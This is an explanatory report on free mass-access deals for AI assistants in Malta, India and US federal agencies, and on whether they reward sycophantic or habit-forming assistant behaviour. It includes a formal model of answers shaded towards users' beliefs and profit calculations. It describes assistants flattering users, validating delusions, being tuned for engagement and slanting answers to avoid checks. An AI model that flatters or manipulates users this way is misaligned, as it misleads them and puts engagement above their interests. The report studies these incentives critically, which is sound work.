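# Free mass access to AI assistants and the incentive to make them flattering or habit-forming

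## What the free access deals are and who pays for them

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Developers usually offer a limited version free and sell a better one by monthly subscription. Since the middle of 2025, they have also provided the better version to very large groups, such as the residents of a country, the customers of a phone company, or the staff of a national government. An access deal is an agreement or offer that gives a large group an AI assistant free or far below its usual price in order to reach more users.

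A developer that gives an assistant away under these deals still wants people to use it, and they may do so because it helps them or because it is pleasant to talk to and hard to stop using. No published study has traced a change in a model's behaviour to a particular access deal. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from the terms of the deals, developers' own accounts of how they train their models, and experiments on users.

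### Some terms

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For example, an assistant might respond to a weak business plan with "This is brilliant, you should quit your job." Politeness alone is not sycophancy, nor is deserved praise.

Engagement is how often and how long people use a product, regardless of how much they gain from it. If one assistant answers a tax question in a minute and another takes forty minutes to give the same help, the second produces far more engagement.

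Sticky behaviour is conduct that prolongs a conversation or brings the user back without serving the user's purpose. For example, an assistant might answer "goodnight" with "Before you go, there's something I noticed about you today." An assistant can do this without flattering the user, or flatter the user and then let them leave, so evidence about sycophancy is not automatically evidence about stickiness.

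The reward signal is the score a model is trained to raise. Developers have the model's answers scored, then adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores can come from paid raters, another model, or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give a thumbs-up more often to "What a lovely poem" than to "The third verse drags", a reward signal based on those ratings will make the assistant more likely to praise the poem.

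An A/B test gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do. For example, an assistant might end every answer with an offer to continue in one group but not in the other. The developer then counts how many people in each group return the next day. Because users are assigned at random, the developer can attribute a clear difference to the version each group saw.

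### A whole country: Malta

Malta, the smallest state in the European Union, made the first deal to offer a paid AI assistant to a whole population. Residents log in to a state website with an eID, Malta's electronic identity, and take a free course that the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a public body, developed with the University of Malta. According to the government's press release for the 16 May launch, *Malta first in the world* (2026), the course takes about two hours and is open to citizens and residents aged 14 and over. Its three core modules cover AI fundamentals, AI in everyday life and AI for learning.

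Anyone who finishes all three gets a code by email, according to Expatax's guide for foreign residents, *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus*. The code gives twelve months of either ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month, or Microsoft 365 Personal, the office suite with Microsoft's Copilot assistant built in. Maltese citizens abroad also qualify, according to OpenAI (2026), whose announcement of the partnership doesn't mention the Microsoft option.

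The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, has twice answered questions in parliament about uptake. By early July, seven weeks in, more than 29,000 people had registered and 15,839 had completed the three modules and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By the start of November, about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished. Those who finished make up roughly 6 per cent of the population, which is a fast start in under six months for a scheme that first requires two hours of study, but far short of the "all citizens" in OpenAI's headline. Neither set of figures separates ChatGPT from Copilot, so OpenAI's share of the 32,000 is unknown.

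The Maltese government has not made public what it pays OpenAI. Darren Carabott, an opposition member, asked Schembri to lay the agreement before parliament. Schembri refused, saying it contained confidential and commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Carabott see it privately. As reported in the Maltese newspaper Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*, Schembri's answer included the November uptake figures but not the contract's value, its commercial conditions or a list of what each party must do.

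Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* estimated the cost of Malta's deal at about $130 million for the year by multiplying the retail price of ChatGPT Plus by the resident population, while allowing that OpenAI's real cost is lower. The scheme will cost far less than that, because the estimate counts small children and assumes that everyone else takes the course. At the same retail price, 32,000 subscriptions come to about $7.7 million, and a government buying in bulk would expect a discount. Emerging Europe also says the deal is part of a €100 million fund for digital technology in Malta's 2026 budget. The government's release mentions the fund but does not link the subscriptions to it.

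Malaysia followed Malta, beginning with a narrower offer. In July 2026 its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, urged young people to embrace free AI subscriptions for 100,000 Malaysians aged 18 to 30, which he presented as a step towards an "AI Nation" (The Star, *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM*, 2026). Malta required people to take a course but did not fix the number of subscriptions. Several older government partnerships cover one profession or one part of the school system. *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens*, by the Euronews reporter Min, mentions Anthropic's project to give Iceland's teachers its assistant, Claude, and OpenAI's work with Greek secondary schools; Estonia has a school assistant of its own.

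### A whole market: India

In India the offers came from companies, three of them within four months, and they dwarf anything a small state could arrange.

Bharti Airtel, a mobile operator, made the first of these deals. On 17 July 2025 it announced a free year of Perplexity Pro for all 360 million of its customers (Airtel, 2025). Perplexity is an American start-up whose product searches the web to answer questions and summarises what it finds; the Pro tier allows more searches and better models. Airtel put the value at ₹17,000 per customer, or about ₹6 trillion (nearly $70 billion) for all of them. No one paid that sum, and retail values are a poor guide to what any of these deals cost.

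Jio, Reliance Industries' mobile network, responded with a Google deal. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025), a joint release of 30 October, announced 18 months of free Google AI Pro, worth ₹35,100, for Jio users. The package includes higher limits on Google's then most capable Gemini model, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM and two terabytes of storage. The offer opened first to customers aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans, and Mathrubhumi later reported that Jio had extended it to every age group.

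The free assistant is available only to customers on a Jio phone plan costing at least ₹349, and only for as long as they stay on such a plan, according to Business Today's *Reliance, Google partner to offer free Gemini Pro AI access* (2025). The assistant's stated value works out at ₹1,950 a month, more than five times the price of the cheapest qualifying plan. Jio thus has its own reason to give away the subscription, since the offer encourages customers to take these plans and stay on them. The two companies did not announce what, if anything, Reliance pays Google for each user.

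OpenAI did without a telecom partner. It had launched ChatGPT Go, a cheap tier between the free version and Plus, in India in August 2025 at about ₹399 a month, and from 4 November it gave the tier away for a year. New users, users of the free version and existing Go subscribers could all claim it. The terms in Business Today's *ChatGPT Go now free for one year in India* (2025) are worth a look:

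- The user must register a credit card or an account with UPI, India's instant-payment system, although OpenAI charges no subscription fee during the year.
- A user who cancels early loses access at once and cannot rejoin from the same account.
- OpenAI may change or end the offer whenever it likes.

The subscription renews at ₹399 a month when the free year ends, unless the user cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026).

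OpenAI itself pays for this offer by forgoing the fee and covering the cost of running the model. Telangana Today reported that demand overloaded the sign-up system and caused payment failures in the first days. None of the companies appears to have published an official count of how many Indians took up any of the three offers. The 360 million in Airtel's announcement is the number of people eligible for Perplexity Pro, not the number who used it.

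### A whole civil service: the United States

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs shared purchasing for the US federal government. Under its OneGov programme, it negotiates with technology companies on behalf of all agencies. In August 2025 it announced that any participating agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for one year for a total of $1, however many people the agency employs. OpenAI also included introductory training, an online community for government users, and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models.

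Google undercut the $1 price the same month with Gemini for Government, which costs $0.47 per agency and runs through 2026. GSA said the offer includes Gemini models, search across an organisation's own files, image and video generation, NotebookLM, ready-made agents for research and idea generation, and tools for staff to build their own agents. The deal extended an earlier one that cut the price of Google Workspace, the company's office software, by 71 per cent for federal agencies.

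Fees this small cannot cover the cost of serving a large department, so the developers pay nearly all of it for the first term. GSA's announcements don't give the number of users. The federal deals also differ from the others in who makes the decision. Maltese residents take a course and choose one of two products, and Indian customers tap a banner or enter card details, but federal employees get whatever assistant their agency has accepted.

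### What each side says it gains

The governments present the deals as a way to build skills and international standing. Ian Borg, Malta's deputy prime minister, said at the launch that "we do not want anyone to be left behind". Schembri spoke of turning an unfamiliar concept into "a practical, everyday aid for our families, students, and workers". In GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*, Kenneth Brincat, who heads the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, described a more modest aim. He wants people to learn what AI is and how to use it responsibly, with the subscription as an incentive to finish the course. In Washington, GSA's acting administrator, Michael Rigas, called effective government use of AI "critical to demonstrating we are the world's AI leader", and a colleague, Josh Gruenbaum, stressed productivity and value for the taxpayer.

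Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance, wants to make intelligence services "accessible to 1.45 billion Indians". The developers use similar language. OpenAI says it is "turning intelligence into a global utility" and compares it to electricity. According to TelecomTalk, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the Indian offer would "help more people across India easily access and benefit from advanced AI". Two Google vice presidents, Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025), likewise wrote in *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI* that the purpose was to widen access to the company's best models.

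No doubt they mean it. But companies usually expect a return when they give away something they sell, and the record of these deals shows fairly well what they get besides money.

The most obvious thing AI companies gain from these deals is users. Airtel was Perplexity's first telecom partner in India, at a time when the start-up was trying to challenge the dominance of Google's parent, Alphabet, according to Daily Excelsior's *Airtel to offer 1-year Perplexity Pro access to users*. India was one of OpenAI's major growth markets, but the company struggled to sell subscriptions there (Outlook Respawn, 2025). Reliance spoke of bringing AI to 500 million Indians and began with the young customers most likely to use it heavily, whom it called "Jio's most active user base", according to Voice&Data's *Reliance and Google partner to bring free Gemini AI Pro*.

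A year is also long enough to form a habit. Before Malta's scheme began, 46.5 per cent of residents had used generative AI in the previous three months, against an EU average of 32.7 per cent. Expatax infers that the scheme is more likely to move people who already use AI from occasional to daily use, and from free versions to paid ones. Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, compared the Maltese deal to the way Amazon and Microsoft won the market for cloud computing: "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". Emerging Europe, which quotes him, adds that people trained on ChatGPT at public expense are more likely to pay for it themselves later. Nobody can check these predictions until enough free years have run out. The complaint about dependence on a single vendor is also weaker than it looks, because every Maltese graduate of the course can choose Microsoft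 instead.

Neither Malta nor OpenAI has published the full terms on which the company may process, store and train on what Maltese users type. Emerging Europe warns that the eID login links their usage to a national identity record. That may overstate the link, since users log in to the course with their eID and receive the subscription afterwards as a code. Whether anyone can join the two records depends on the unpublished terms. When the free year ends, users keep their account and past conversations, and a long history with one assistant is a reason not to start again with another.

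OpenAI also plans to earn money from users in India who pay little or nothing. In August 2026 it said it would show advertisements there to users of its free tier and of Go, the tier it had given away the previous autumn. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reports the company's assurances that advertisers will not see users' chats or personal details and that no advertisements will appear beside sensitive topics such as health or politics.

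The deals can also help OpenAI's reputation. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's unit for deals with governments, ended his statement on Malta with "Where Malta leads, I hope others will follow." Malta is a small customer, with half a million people, but it is an excellent reference for OpenAI to give other governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly described the American deal as putting AI "in the hands of the people serving our country".

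The last return is a good position when the next contract comes up, because a supplier whose product the staff or the citizens already use has an advantage over its rivals. In the Reliance release, besides the free subscriptions, Reliance helps Google Cloud bring its AI chips to Indian organisations and helps sell Gemini Enterprise, Google's paid assistant for businesses. Microsoft joined the Maltese scheme a year after the government introduced Copilot across the public service. Google's 47-cent offer followed its discount on Workspace. None of the announcements gives a developer a right to later business, and Gruenbaum argued that the Google deal protects agencies' freedom to choose by adding to their options. In Malta, Brincat told GovInsider that the government had not decided whether to fund a second year.

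The price, length, eligibility rules and product tier of the deals are all at least partly public. The announcements by the Maltese government, OpenAI, Reliance and GSA contain no terms on how an assistant must behave towards its users. The Maltese agreement, which is unpublished, may contain such a term.

| Deal | Product | Who can have it | Length | Price and payer | Official uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
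| Malta, AI for All (May 2026) | ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal with Copilot | Citizens and residents aged 14 and over who finish the course | 12 months | Free to the user; state's payment undisclosed | About 32,000 had finished the course by November 2026 |
| Airtel–Perplexity (July 2025) | Perplexity Pro | 360 million Airtel customers | 12 months | Free to the user; split between the companies unclear | No figure |
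| Jio–Gemini (October 2025) | Google AI Pro | Jio customers on unlimited 5G plans, at first only those aged 18–25 | 18 months | Free with a phone plan from ₹349; split between the companies unclear | No figure |
| ChatGPT Go in India (November 2025) | ChatGPT Go | New users, free users and existing Go subscribers | 12 months | Free to the user; OpenAI forgoes about ₹399 a month | No figure |
| OneGov–OpenAI (August 2025) | ChatGPT Enterprise | Participating US federal agencies | 1 year | $1 per agency; OpenAI carries the rest | No figure |
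| OneGov–Google (August 2025) | Gemini for Government | US federal agencies | Through 2026 | $0.47 per agency; Google carries the rest | No figure |

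## Three views of what the deals do to assistant behaviour

The published terms of the access deals let developers decide how an assistant treats its users, and people disagree about how the deals will affect its behaviour. Some expect them to reward behaviour that keeps users coming back. Others think that cost, reputation and competition restrain developers. A third group attributes sycophancy to causes that operate with or without a deal, in which case it matters little who pays for the subscription.

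Almost everyone who has argued these positions in public was writing about free assistants or consumer AI in general, not access deals. Their arguments do not always apply to the deals for Malta or the American civil service.

### The deals reward sticky behaviour

The case for this view is a chain of four steps, and it needs all of them.

One view starts from the fact that the user doesn't pay. Someone who spends $20 a month on a disappointing assistant cancels, and the developer loses the money. A Maltese resident in her free year may stop using the assistant, but if it keeps her chatting to no purpose, she gets no bill that would make her wonder whether it is worth it. The officials who signed the contract aren't part of her conversations and can't tell whether they are useful.

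Next, both sides measure success by the number of users. Malta's economy minister gives parliament figures for registrations and completed courses, and in October 2026 OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* opened with the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. So far this step is weaker than it looks, because the Maltese figures count people who earned a subscription by finishing a course before they opened the assistant, so its manner can't have affected the count. The assistant's manner would begin to matter if a government considered how many people still used the product when deciding whether to fund a second year.

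The third step is that the developer recovers its outlay only if the habit outlasts the free period. OpenAI loses money on an Indian user of ChatGPT Go who stops using it in the third month, but one who still opens it every morning in the twelfth may start paying ₹399 a month, and will see advertisements in the meantime. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, offers billing by view or by click and recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. The advertisements appear below ChatGPT's responses, so each further conversation gives OpenAI another place to put one.

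The last step is how developers choose between versions of a model. They change their assistants often, and can run an A/B test before releasing a change to everyone. Helpfulness is hard to measure, but developers can easily count how many users return the next day. An update that gives better answers to tax questions should raise that count, but so might one that praises users more, ends each answer with another offer, or avoids "I don't know" so that users don't try a rival. The developer sees only that the count rose, and so could select for habit-forming behaviour without intending to.

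A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each proposed update changes the assistant's usefulness and its stickiness by independent random amounts of the same typical size, and that both qualities bring users back equally well. The developer releases every update that raises the return rate, which will be about half of them. Without anyone intending to make the assistant stickier, the released updates raise both usefulness and stickiness by an average of 0.56 of a standard deviation.

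This argument depends heavily on the assumption that stickiness and usefulness work equally well, which may be false. A/B tests are also a slow way to shape a model, because each one yields little more than a yes or a no on one update, while training can use a score for each of a very large number of answers. A/B tests may come to matter more, though, as OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for running them, in September 2025.

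The fullest public statement of the worry is Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which is about consumer AI in general. In it, Erie Meyer, Stephanie Nguyen, Laura Edelson and Jonathan Mayer, all former technology officials of US federal agencies, start from the point that AI companies have an incentive to make products that users enjoy, and that making a chatbot agreeable or flattering is one way to do it. They attribute the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 partly to the extra weight the company had put on user satisfaction.

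Twelve days later, Nguyen and Meyer, with Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, published a list of questions for AI companies, Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025). *AI Sycophancy* asks whether the company has run A/B tests comparing sycophantic with non-sycophantic behaviour to see the effect on retention or on conversion to paid accounts, and how far executives' pay depends on user growth or on daily messages per active user. Clear answers would settle much of the argument about the fourth step. No developer appears to have answered publicly, and the list is not evidence of what the answers would be.

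Journalists have made a stronger claim. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI tuned the chatbot specifically to raise interaction rates. If that is right, the fourth step has already happened at least once, in a consumer product with no government or telecom company involved.

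Critics of advertising make a narrower version of the argument. A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged OpenAI's pledge not to optimise for time spent the hardest of its advertising promises to keep. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* proposes that regulators force a strict separation between the staff who tune the advertising and the staff who work on alignment (making the model behave as intended). Their concern applies to Indians on ChatGPT Go, but not to Maltese residents on ChatGPT Plus or federal employees on ChatGPT Enterprise, because OpenAI shows no advertisements on those two plans.

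### Cost, reputation and competition restrain developers

The companies themselves are the main proponents of the opposite view. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI argues that its interests match the user's, because a person whom ChatGPT really helps will want more of it and "decide to subscribe for the long haul".

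OpenAI repeated the commitment when it announced advertising. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), a 16 January post by the executive Fidji Simo, sets out five principles, including that advertisements don't influence answers. The most relevant here is "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and the company adds that it puts trust and user experience above revenue. Simo presented advertising as a way to pay for wider access, with fewer limits for people on the free and Go tiers.

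The advertising business has since grown quickly. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that users rarely dismissed the advertisements. By the end of August advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October OpenAI was selling advertisements in 89 countries and still said that the January principles guided them. The latest figure, which the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave in early December, is $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Both figures are recent revenue projected over twelve months, and the higher one came right after Cyber Monday, so it probably overstates a normal month. Even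 so, a promise that cost OpenAI nothing in January now applies to a business with substantial revenue.

The promise also has a gap, because it covers how long people use ChatGPT but not how often. In the same August 2025 post, OpenAI said that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Returning often does show that, but an assistant could also bring people back every morning with short, pleasant, flattering answers. It would do very well on this measure without adding a minute to anyone's session. OpenAI has said that it tracks return visits, but not that it trains its models to increase them.

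Anthropic has refused advertising, for reasons that partly support the other side. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even advertisements kept apart from the answers would give the company a reason to maximise how long people use its assistant and how often they return. Neither figure necessarily reflects how much the assistant helps, and "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one". Anthropic also expects advertising incentives to spread once a company has revenue targets to meet. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it has a commercial interest in making a rival's income look corrupting, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. Two leading developers disagree about whether a written principle can stop a financial incentive from changing how an assistant behaves.

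Anthropic's post is also a rare case of a developer mentioning access deals when discussing the incentive to maximise engagement. It lists national education pilots with several governments among the ways the company widens access without selling users' attention to advertisers. On this view, government deals are an alternative to business models that reward engagement, whereas the sceptics think the deals themselves create that incentive. Anthropic leaves open the possibility of changing its position on advertising and promises to explain why if it does.

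The argument that may fit the access deals best is about cost, and none of these posts makes it. A longer conversation uses more computing, but under a free year or a $1 contract nobody pays the developer more for it. If an assistant stretches a one-minute tax answer to forty minutes, serving that federal employee costs the developer far more. How much this discourages longer conversations depends on how the developer is paid under each deal.

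Competition is the other restraint. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) described reports of a "code red" memo in which Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would delay its advertising plans, among other projects, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Under pressure from rivals, OpenAI put the product ahead of revenue, but only briefly, since the advertisements went live in February. Improving the product could also mean making it more agreeable, if that wins users.

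Competition discourages flattery only if users notice it and mind, and some do. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025. People there had learned to recognise stock praise. One had given ChatGPT deliberately weak start-up ideas, and it endorsed each of them. Others ran the same request through Claude or Gemini and found that these criticised work ChatGPT had praised. Some users lost trust as a result, but people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and valued it.

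It is unclear how far this applies to access deals. Noshin and colleagues found their material by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so they can't estimate what share of ordinary users notice it, and members of a ChatGPT forum presumably have more practice with assistants than the average user. A Maltese pensioner who has just taken a two-hour course has probably never asked two assistants the same question. A federal employee may notice the flattery at once but still have to use whatever assistant her agency has accepted.

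### Sycophancy has other roots

Researchers had documented sycophancy in language models by 2023, two years before Airtel gave away its first Perplexity subscription, so it can't have originated with the deals.

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, list three explanations for sycophancy from earlier work. The first is that raters who judge a model's answers for training often favour whichever one sides with the user. The second is that users often like agreeable assistants, and models trained on their reactions learn to exploit this. The third is that sycophancy increases as models get larger and as developers train them to follow instructions. Only the second depends on who the ordinary users are, so a deal that brings in millions of new people could make much difference only through users' reactions.

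Sanmi Koyejo, who studies sycophancy at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing it would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Koyejo was talking about ChatGPT and similar systems, not access deals. Even Georgetown Law, for all its attention to incentives, describes an industry-wide problem with no single feature that a developer could switch off. If this is right, cancelling every access deal would leave assistants about as flattering as they are today. The argument from timing doesn't rule out the possibility that the deals add a new cause to an old one. It also covers only sycophancy, so an assistant that keeps people using it without flattering them would need a separate explanation.

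### How a firm can come to flatter without rewarding agreement

Xiaoyu Cheng and Pëllumb Reshidi, economists at Florida State University, have proposed another cause of flattery. In their mathematical model, published on 1 December 2026, the assistant ends up slanting its answers towards the user's opinion even though the company gains nothing when it agrees with her.

A user asks a question and reveals the answer she expects. The assistant has some evidence of its own. An honest assistant starts from her expectation and moves towards what its evidence suggests, going further when the evidence is better. Cheng and Reshidi measure the assistant's precision as the fraction of that distance it moves, from 0 if it knows nothing to 1 if it knows everything.

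The company advertises a high precision, say 0.97, perhaps based on the model's results in mathematics. On this user's topic the true figure may be much lower, say 0.3. She doesn't know which figure applies and tries to infer it from the answers. The company wants her to believe the advertised figure, because she will leave once she is convinced that the assistant is worse than promised. So during training the company sets a rule that converts the model's honest assessment into the answer she sees. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to her expectation than the honest assessment is, and exaggerated if it is further away.

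If the user never checks anything, the company's best rule is to exaggerate how far the assistant's answers depart from what the user expects. Well-informed assistants give bold answers because they have grounds to depart from what people expect, so a poorly informed one can pass for well informed by being bold. With the two figures above, the rule multiplies every departure from the user's expectation by 1.8, whereas flattery would move answers closer to that expectation.

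If she instead checks a fixed share of answers, regardless of what they say, the company exaggerates less, because a check reveals the truth and an exaggerated answer tends to be further from it. The multiplier falls to about 1.19 if she checks a quarter of the answers, and is still about 1.06 if she checks all of them. Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best choice.

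Most people, though, look up answers that surprise them and accept those they expected, rather than checking at a fixed rate. A check hurts a poorly informed assistant even when its answer was honest, because its honest answers have larger errors than advertised. Answers close to the user's expectation have an advantage, since she will probably accept them unchecked. In the paper's worked case, the chance of a check rises from zero for an answer that matches her expectation to about a quarter for a very surprising one. The best rule then shifts about 85 per cent of the assistant's assessments towards what she already thought and exaggerates the rest, which are furthest from her view.

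A small example shows the trade-off. When the advertised precision is close to perfect, the company's problem shrinks to choosing the answer with the lowest value of

chance of a check × (*v* + *d*²)

where *v* is the expected squared error of the assistant's honest answer and *d* is how far the company has moved the answer away from it. Say a user thinks a new kitchen will cost €10,000. The assistant's honest estimate is €14,000, with a typical error of €3,000, so *v* is 9 if we count in thousands. She checks 20 per cent of answers that match her guess, and 5 percentage points more for every €1,000 of difference.

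| Answer given | Chance of a check | *v* + *d*² | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 | 45% | 10.00 | 4.50 |
| €14,000 (honest) | 40% | 9.00 | 3.60 |
| €13,400 | 37% | 9.36 | 3.46 |
| €12,000 | 30% | 13.00 | 3.90 |
| €10,000 (her guess) | 20% | 25.00 | 5.00 |

The lowest point is at about €13,360, a modest and plausible shift towards her guess. Moving the answer the first few hundred euros adds very little error, because the formula squares the distance, and it makes her noticeably less likely to look the price up. Moving it all the way to her guess would be a mistake, because she sometimes checks, and the answer would then look very bad.

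Giving assistants to millions of inexperienced people would not strengthen this effect merely because novices are trusting. Mathematically, the best rule is the same whether the user starts out 10 per cent or 90 per cent sure that the advertisement is true. Checking less often doesn't strengthen the effect either, since halving every chance in the table leaves the best answer at €13,360. But for an assistant advertised as merely good, fewer checks push towards exaggeration, and a population that never checked anything would get bold answers.

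The effect of mass access depends on which answers people check. Suppose newcomers check only 12 per cent of the answers they expected, instead of 20, but their checking increases with surprise at the same rate as before. The best answer then shifts to about €13,110. The strength of the user's opinion matters too. Where advertised precision is high, Cheng and Reshidi find heavier shading on topics where the assistant remains very uncertain relative to how much its honest answers vary. This happens when prior opinion is firm and the assistant has little evidence of its own. A first-time user with only a vague idea of pension law gives the assistant little to agree with. Language could also matter if an assistant advertised on English tests is less reliable in Maltese, although the effect fades again on topics where the assistant knows almost nothing. Mass access might therefore strengthen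 or weaken the effect, and nobody seems to have measured how the people in these schemes check what they read.

Government office workers are one group of users who fit the assumption well. A user who only wanted the most accurate estimate would have less reason to check a surprising answer, since bold answers are more likely to come from a good model. Checking makes sense when surprising answers carry higher stakes. In a fair amount of government office work, for example, a user will be blamed for an error only if the answer led her to depart from the status quo.

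Cheng and Reshidi's account is theoretical. They have no data from any company and don't show that a developer has ever set such a rule. Their account covers answers that lean towards the user's opinion, but not gushing praise or attempts to prolong a chat. It predicts that sycophancy differs between topics, and they cite an experiment by Çelebi and colleagues in which models gave in to a self-declared expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. That result would also fit a simpler explanation, that models are just less confident about law.

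The model is also hard to use in support of the view that the deals are irrelevant. In it, developers make assistants sycophantic only to keep users who would otherwise leave for an assistant they believe is better. Reputation and competition, which are supposed to restrain developers, therefore produce the sycophancy. A developer with twelve months to convince a country that its assistant is worth paying for fully has this motive.

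### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and evidence can bear on each of them.

One question is whether the form of payment changes what a developer gains from an extra hour of use. The stickiness argument holds only if that hour earns the developer money, whether through renewals, advertising or a charge for the text processed. The cost argument holds only if the hour loses money. If sycophancy has other causes, assistants should behave much the same however the developer is paid.

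Access deals could also affect assistant behaviour through training, by supplying an enormous number of thumbs-up ratings from people new to the technology. If training on such ratings makes models more flattering, the deals directly affect behaviour even where nobody at the company is trying to raise usage.

Assistant behaviour also depends on whether people want flattery. If they return to an assistant that flatters them, A/B tests will select for flattery and competition will make it worse. Both push assistants to flatter less if people tire of it, as some of the Reddit users did.

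Finally, developers and governments may be unable to tell from their figures why someone came back. OpenAI treats a daily return as a sign of usefulness. Unless another measurement can distinguish users who were helped from those who got hooked, a well-meaning developer could release the wrong version and take the figures as proof that it was right.

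## How the form of payment changes the incentive

Whether a developer gains from keeping a user talking depends on what it earns from each message, what each answer costs to compute, and whether heavier use makes the person more likely to pay later. For one user over one year, these add up to

profit = *F* + (*a* − *c*)*m* + *ρ*(*m*)*V*

where

- *F* is the fixed fee the developer receives for that user, which is zero in a free year
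- *m* is the number of messages the user sends
- *a* is the revenue from each message, through advertising or a charge for usage
- *c* is the computing cost of answering a message
- *ρ*(*m*) is the chance that the user converts to a paid plan or renews, which may rise with use
- *V* is what a user who converts or renews is then worth to the developer.

One more message changes the profit by

*a* − *c* + *ρ*′(*m*)*V*

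where *ρ*′(*m*) is the amount by which that message raises the chance of conversion. If the sum is positive, the developer gains from anything that makes people write more.

A flat fee stays the same however long conversations last, so its size doesn't affect OpenAI's incentive to prolong them. Maltese taxpayers have good reason to ask what their government pays, but they couldn't learn from the amount whether the company gains from longer conversations.

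| How the developer earns money | Gain from one more message | Sign | Nearest deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, no renewal in prospect | −*c* | Always negative | The $1 federal contracts, if nobody expected a second term |
| Free trial | *ρ*′*V* − *c* | Either | Malta; Perplexity and Gemini in India; ChatGPT Go in India until August 2026 |
| Advertising | *a* − *c* + *ρ*′*V* | Positive once advertising covers the computing | ChatGPT Go in India since August 2026 |
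| Consumption pricing | *a* − *c* + *ρ*′*V* | Positive if the price exceeds the cost, unless the bill puts the buyer off renewing | ChatGPT for US agencies since October 2026 |

A developer offering a free trial gains more from extra use by light users than by heavy users. A few more visits could form a habit in someone who opens the assistant twice a month, but someone who already uses it for hours a day has probably decided whether to pay, so their further messages only add cost. The developer should therefore want many light users to return often for short sessions, and heavy users to write less.

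### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a change to the assistant leads each user to send ten more messages a month, or 120 over the free year, and makes each user half a percentage point more likely to start paying. If a paying user is worth $30, the change brings in 0.005 × $30 = $0.15 per user, before subtracting computing costs.

If a message costs $0.001 to answer, the 120 messages cost $0.12 and the developer makes $0.03. At $0.002 a message, they cost $0.24 and the developer loses $0.09. If each message also earns $0.002 from advertising, that covers the higher computing cost and the developer keeps the whole $0.15. Without advertising, the developer breaks even at an eighth of a cent per message, so a modest change in computing costs can determine whether it makes or loses money.

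The example favours the view that trials reward stickiness, because half a percentage point more users paying would be a large gain from ten messages a month. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid for it. On the other hand, the example counts only $30 per new subscriber, about six months of fees for ChatGPT Go. A Maltese resident who goes on to pay for ChatGPT Plus brings in $120 over six months, which would quadruple the gain from the same half point.

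The formula does not include the user's reason for writing more. She may find the assistant good at explaining her electricity bill, or she may enjoy its compliments. A more useful assistant can also receive fewer messages, because a good first answer can make three follow-up questions unnecessary. The table compares the change above with one that raises conversion just as much but reduces each user's messages by 120 a year.

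| Cost per message | Advertising per message | 120 more messages | 120 fewer messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | none | +$0.03 | +$0.27 |
| $0.002 | none | −$0.09 | +$0.39 |
| $0.002 | $0.002 | +$0.15 | +$0.15 |
| $0.002 | $0.004 | +$0.39 | −$0.09 |

Without advertising, the developer does best with an assistant that people like and that finishes quickly. When advertising revenue exactly covers the cost of computing, the developer has no reason to care about the number of messages. Once advertising earns more than the computing costs, shorter conversations reduce the developer's profit, and in the last row the developer loses money when the assistant gets the answer right the first time.

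### What happened when the free years in India ran out

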